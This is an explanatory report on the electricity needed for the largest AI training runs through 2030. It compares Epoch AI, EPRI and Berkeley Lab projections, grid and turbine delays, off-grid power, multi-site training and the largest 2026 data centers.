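- **A shorter number format.** Training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers roughly doubles the computation per watt.
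- **Longer training.** Runs have lengthened by about 20% a year. At that rate they would last 3 times as long by 2030, or about seven months instead of Llama's 72 days.

Together these divide the power requirement by 24:

5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 208

27 MW × 208 ≈ 5.6 GW, or about 6 GW

Longer training spreads the same energy over more days, so it reduces the power needed but not the total electricity used. The result depends heavily on how quickly runs lengthen. If they lengthened by only 10% a year, the same calculation would give about 9.5 GW.

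### What one developer could obtain

Epoch AI estimated the supply in three steps:

1. US data centers had about 40 GW of power capacity. At 15% growth a year, they would have about 90 GW in 2030.
2. Uses other than AI took up about 37 GW. At 8% growth a year, they would need about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI.
3. The company with the most AI capacity might hold 33% of it and devote 80% of its share to one run. That is 26% of the total, or about 8 GW.

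The 30 GW figure is the difference between two large projections, so it changes sharply with the growth rate. Epoch AI considered growth of 10–30% a year achievable. With the other assumptions fixed, that range leaves about 3 to 35 GW for the largest run. Epoch AI's own range of 2–45 GW also allows for uncertainty in the other assumptions.

A developer would have to spread the run over many sites to reach that range. Epoch AI expected 1–5 GW for a single campus. The low end is based on Amazon's contract for 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the high end on reports that Microsoft and OpenAI were considering a 5 GW campus.

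Epoch AI also estimated the largest run that three other constraints would allow.

| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency (delays between steps that must happen in sequence) | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" projects that power will limit training runs first, followed by chips. Its median estimate of chip supply allows a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, whereas 8 GW of power supports only a little more than 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. But the ranges for power and chips overlap so much that the order is uncertain. The memory shortage that the IEA described in 2026 could make chips the tighter limit for the next year or two.

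### A demand forecast in place of a supply limit

Epoch AI's 90 GW is a figure for capacity. At 50% capacity utilization, it corresponds to:

90 GW × 0.5 × 8.76 ≈ 394 TWh a year

The estimate based on Epoch AI's 15% growth rate is close to the 404 TWh in EPRI's fastest scenario from May 2024. The two figures are not independent, because Epoch AI cited that scenario, along with a Goldman Sachs projection of 400 TWh, to support its growth rate.

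Both projections describe how much electricity data centers might use, not the most that power plants and the grid could supply. Epoch AI acknowledged using forecasts of actual growth to judge what growth was feasible, and called the result "arguably conservative." If developers wanted more power and paid for it, supply might grow faster than forecast.

The reply is reasonable if the forecast growth is achievable. EPRI's 15% rate doesn't show that it is, because the rate came from an assessment of AI growth and efficiency, not a study of the grid. Epoch AI's evidence from utilities is more relevant. Dominion was planning for data-center growth of 10–15% a year, and another Virginia utility, NOVEC, expected 17%.

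Newer demand projections show how much depends on this choice. Berkeley Lab's 2026 reference case of 649 TWh in 2030 implies about 148 GW of capacity at 50% utilization. As an illustration, the calculation below puts that figure into Epoch AI's method and holds the other assumptions fixed:

148 GW − 60 GW = 88 GW for AI

88 GW × 26% ≈ 23 GW for one run

Total capacity is 64% higher than in the original calculation, but the power available for one run nearly triples, from 8 GW to 23 GW. Neither figure is a supply limit, because Berkeley Lab assumes that every server a company buys will get power.

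The largest training run may get less than 26% of the power available for AI nationally. Berkeley Lab expects training to account for 20% of AI servers' power use in 2030. If the largest developer devoted 20% of its capacity to one run instead of 80%, that run would have about 6 GW, even with 88 GW available for AI nationally.

Developers also need computing power for experiments. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that final training runs made up less than a quarter of research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. A seven-month run on 80% of a company's capacity would use nearly half of the computing it has that year for all purposes, including serving customers. A company could concentrate its machines on one run for a shorter time, but the run would be smaller.

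### Grid delays and ways around them

New transmission lines in the United States typically take about 10 years, according to Epoch AI. New power plants also wait for permission to connect, because grid operators must first study how each one would affect the network. The median wait has grown from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months, the magazine Works in Progress reports. A plant that joined the queue in January 2026 and waited that long would connect in August 2030. The IEA estimates a shorter wait for transformers, of two to three years.

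SemiAnalysis forecasts that the United States will add barely 15 GW a year of firm capacity (capacity that grid operators can count on when demand peaks) and that the country's spare capacity will run out by 2027. Berkeley Lab's projection implies that data-center capacity will grow by about 17 GW a year from 2024 to 2030. Data centers rarely all draw their maximum at once. Dominion's data centers reached 62% of their combined maximum in 2023, and at that rate the combined peak of US data centers would still rise by about 11 GW a year. That would leave little new capacity for factories, homes and other users. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, therefore treats electricity as the tightest constraint on US computing.

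Developers can avoid much of the wait by generating power on site, usually with natural gas. Ostrovsky cites a 140 MW data center that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought online in 122 days. In October 2025, Epoch AI wrote in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* that it knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation. But Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that the largest campuses proposed in the first half of 2026 featured fully off-grid power.

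However, gas turbines are also back-ordered. According to a report quoted by Parekh in *AI*, waits for large turbines had reached five to seven years by late 2025, and makers of small ones had almost sold out until 2028. A developer that has not yet ordered large turbines is unlikely to have them running by 2030.

The existing grid may also be able to supply more power, because it has idle capacity except when demand peaks. Norris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that it could supply another 76 GW if data centers cut their use at peak times by the equivalent of about 22 hours a year. Ostrovsky points out that if this were easy, data centers would already be doing it.

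Cost is a smaller obstacle than time. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that building and running a gas plant with carbon capture would add about $6,000, or 20%, to the cost of a $30,000 H100. It expected power to reach 40% of chip costs by 2030 because computation per dollar was improving faster than computation per watt, so each dollar spent on chips would require twice as much power.

More recent estimates of the cost of off-grid power are also low enough for developers to pay extra to get power sooner. SemiAnalysis estimates that an off-grid power plant for a 1 GW data center costs about $5 billion, excluding fuel. Epoch AI estimates that the computing hardware for such a site costs about $30 billion. SemiAnalysis also calculates that 1 GW of inference can bring in $100 billion a year, enough to cover the cost of the plant in less than three weeks.

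### Training across several sites

A single campus can face power limits that are hard to overcome by spending more. The largest US power plant, the Grand Coulee Dam, has a capacity of 6.8 GW, and the country's highest-capacity transmission corridors carry 6–7 GW over long distances. A developer that needs more power for a training run may have to split the run across several locations.

The simplest way to train a model across several sites is data parallelism. Each site holds a copy of the model, processes part of each batch of training data, and calculates how the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) should change. The sites then combine their results, update their copies and begin the next batch.

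Distance between sites can slow a training run because they must exchange results after every batch. In October 2025, Epoch AI analyzed a hypothetical 10 GW run split across 23 sites, each near a gas plant with spare capacity, and connected by 4,800 km of optical fiber. Each batch would take almost 5 seconds to process. A signal would take 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, and the full exchange would take about 220 milliseconds with very fast links. Even if processing stopped during each exchange, the exchanges would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

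Google has already split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested a similar method between two data centers 1,000 km apart. Nvidia's test used a model with 340 billion parameters, while Epoch AI's hypothetical model has 72 trillion, so training at that scale would still be a large engineering step. Using more sites also adds equipment that can fail and permits to obtain.

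Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large single campuses and to divide a training run among sites only when they cannot get enough power in one place. It doubts that the gas plants in the example could spare so much capacity. Still, the example suggests that a training run is limited less by the largest available site than by the total capacity one developer can assemble and connect.

### The 2025 forecast and later revisions

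In August 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI published a joint forecast, EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025). Unlike the 2024 study, it estimates only how much power the largest runs would need and does not model the limits on supply in detail. It uses a simple relationship:

growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in run length × growth in efficiency)

Computation for the largest runs had grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. The researchers expected hardware efficiency to improve by 33–52% a year, including gains from shorter number formats. They expected runs to lengthen by only 10–20% a year, because many already lasted more than 100 days and developers want to move on to newer methods. The lower values give the fastest growth in power:

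4.2 ÷ (1.10 × 1.33) ≈ 2.9 times a year

The power drawn by the largest AI training runs has historically grown 2.2-fold a year. The largest runs of 2025 drew 100–150 MW, and Epoch AI projects 1–2 GW by 2028. Using this and other growth rates, it forecasts that the largest run in 2030 will draw 4–16 GW (10th to 90th percentile). In another analysis, based on the power of leading AI supercomputers, Epoch AI projects 9 GW in 2030.

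The upper end of the range is less convincing than the lower end because it depends on companies building larger clusters to make up for training runs that stop getting longer. EPRI acknowledges that companies might accept slower growth in computation instead.

The paper also projects that total US AI capacity could grow from about 5 GW in 2025 to more than 50 GW in 2030. The starting figure now looks low. Epoch AI later estimated that running every AI chip sold worldwide as of 2025 would take about 30 GW. The paper assumed that the United States had half of the world's AI capacity, which would mean about 15 GW, although companies may not have installed all of those chips yet. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) says that SemiAnalysis's earlier forecast of more than 28 GW in the United States by 2026 "proved very accurate."

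Epoch AI's estimates of US AI capacity in 2030 have risen steeply, while those for the largest run have changed less.

| Date of estimate | Largest run in 2030 | US AI capacity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 6 GW needed, 8 GW available | About 30 GW |
| August 2025 | 4–16 GW needed | More than 50 GW |
| July 2026 | 10 GW needed if trends continue | 100 GW if trends continue |

### Sites and training runs in 2026

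The largest AI data center in November 2026 was Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its computing capacity at 1,037 MW, compared with 946 MW for Colossus 2, built by Musk's company, and 824 MW for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI infers its capacity figures from satellite images, permits and chip counts, and about 80% of them should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

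New Carlisle can draw about 1.2 GW including cooling, which is already within the 2025 forecast's range for the largest training run in 2028. But one run may not use the whole site. If power use grows 2.2 to 2.9 times a year from 100–150 MW, a run would need roughly 220–435 MW in 2026. A third of New Carlisle's power, roughly training's share of AI power in 2025, would be about 400 MW. The largest sites can therefore support a run growing at the projected rate.

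It is less clear whether any developer has carried out such a run, because companies often disclose too little about their training to estimate its power. The last well-documented record is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 after training it on a cluster of about 150 MW. Its training used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about three times the amount expected by that date if training compute had grown fourfold a year from Llama 3.1. In July 2026, Ostrovsky put recent frontier training at around 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a round figure for leading models in general, so it does not show that the largest runs have stopped growing.

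Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. This is close to the historical growth in training power. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, as companies install more efficient chips.

The sites now under construction would not keep up that pace. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, just over twice New Carlisle's current size about 18 months later. Companies still have time to add larger sites before 2030 if they can get power as quickly as before, since the biggest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years.

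A developer would probably have to combine sites to power a 6 GW run. In April 2026, Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's Stargate sites in the United States would exceed a combined 9 GW by 2029, although only 0.3 GW was operating at the time. If OpenAI completes them, devoting 80% of 9 GW to one run would provide about 7 GW, enough for the run Epoch AI described in 2024, while devoting a third would provide 3 GW, less than the low end of the 2025 forecast.
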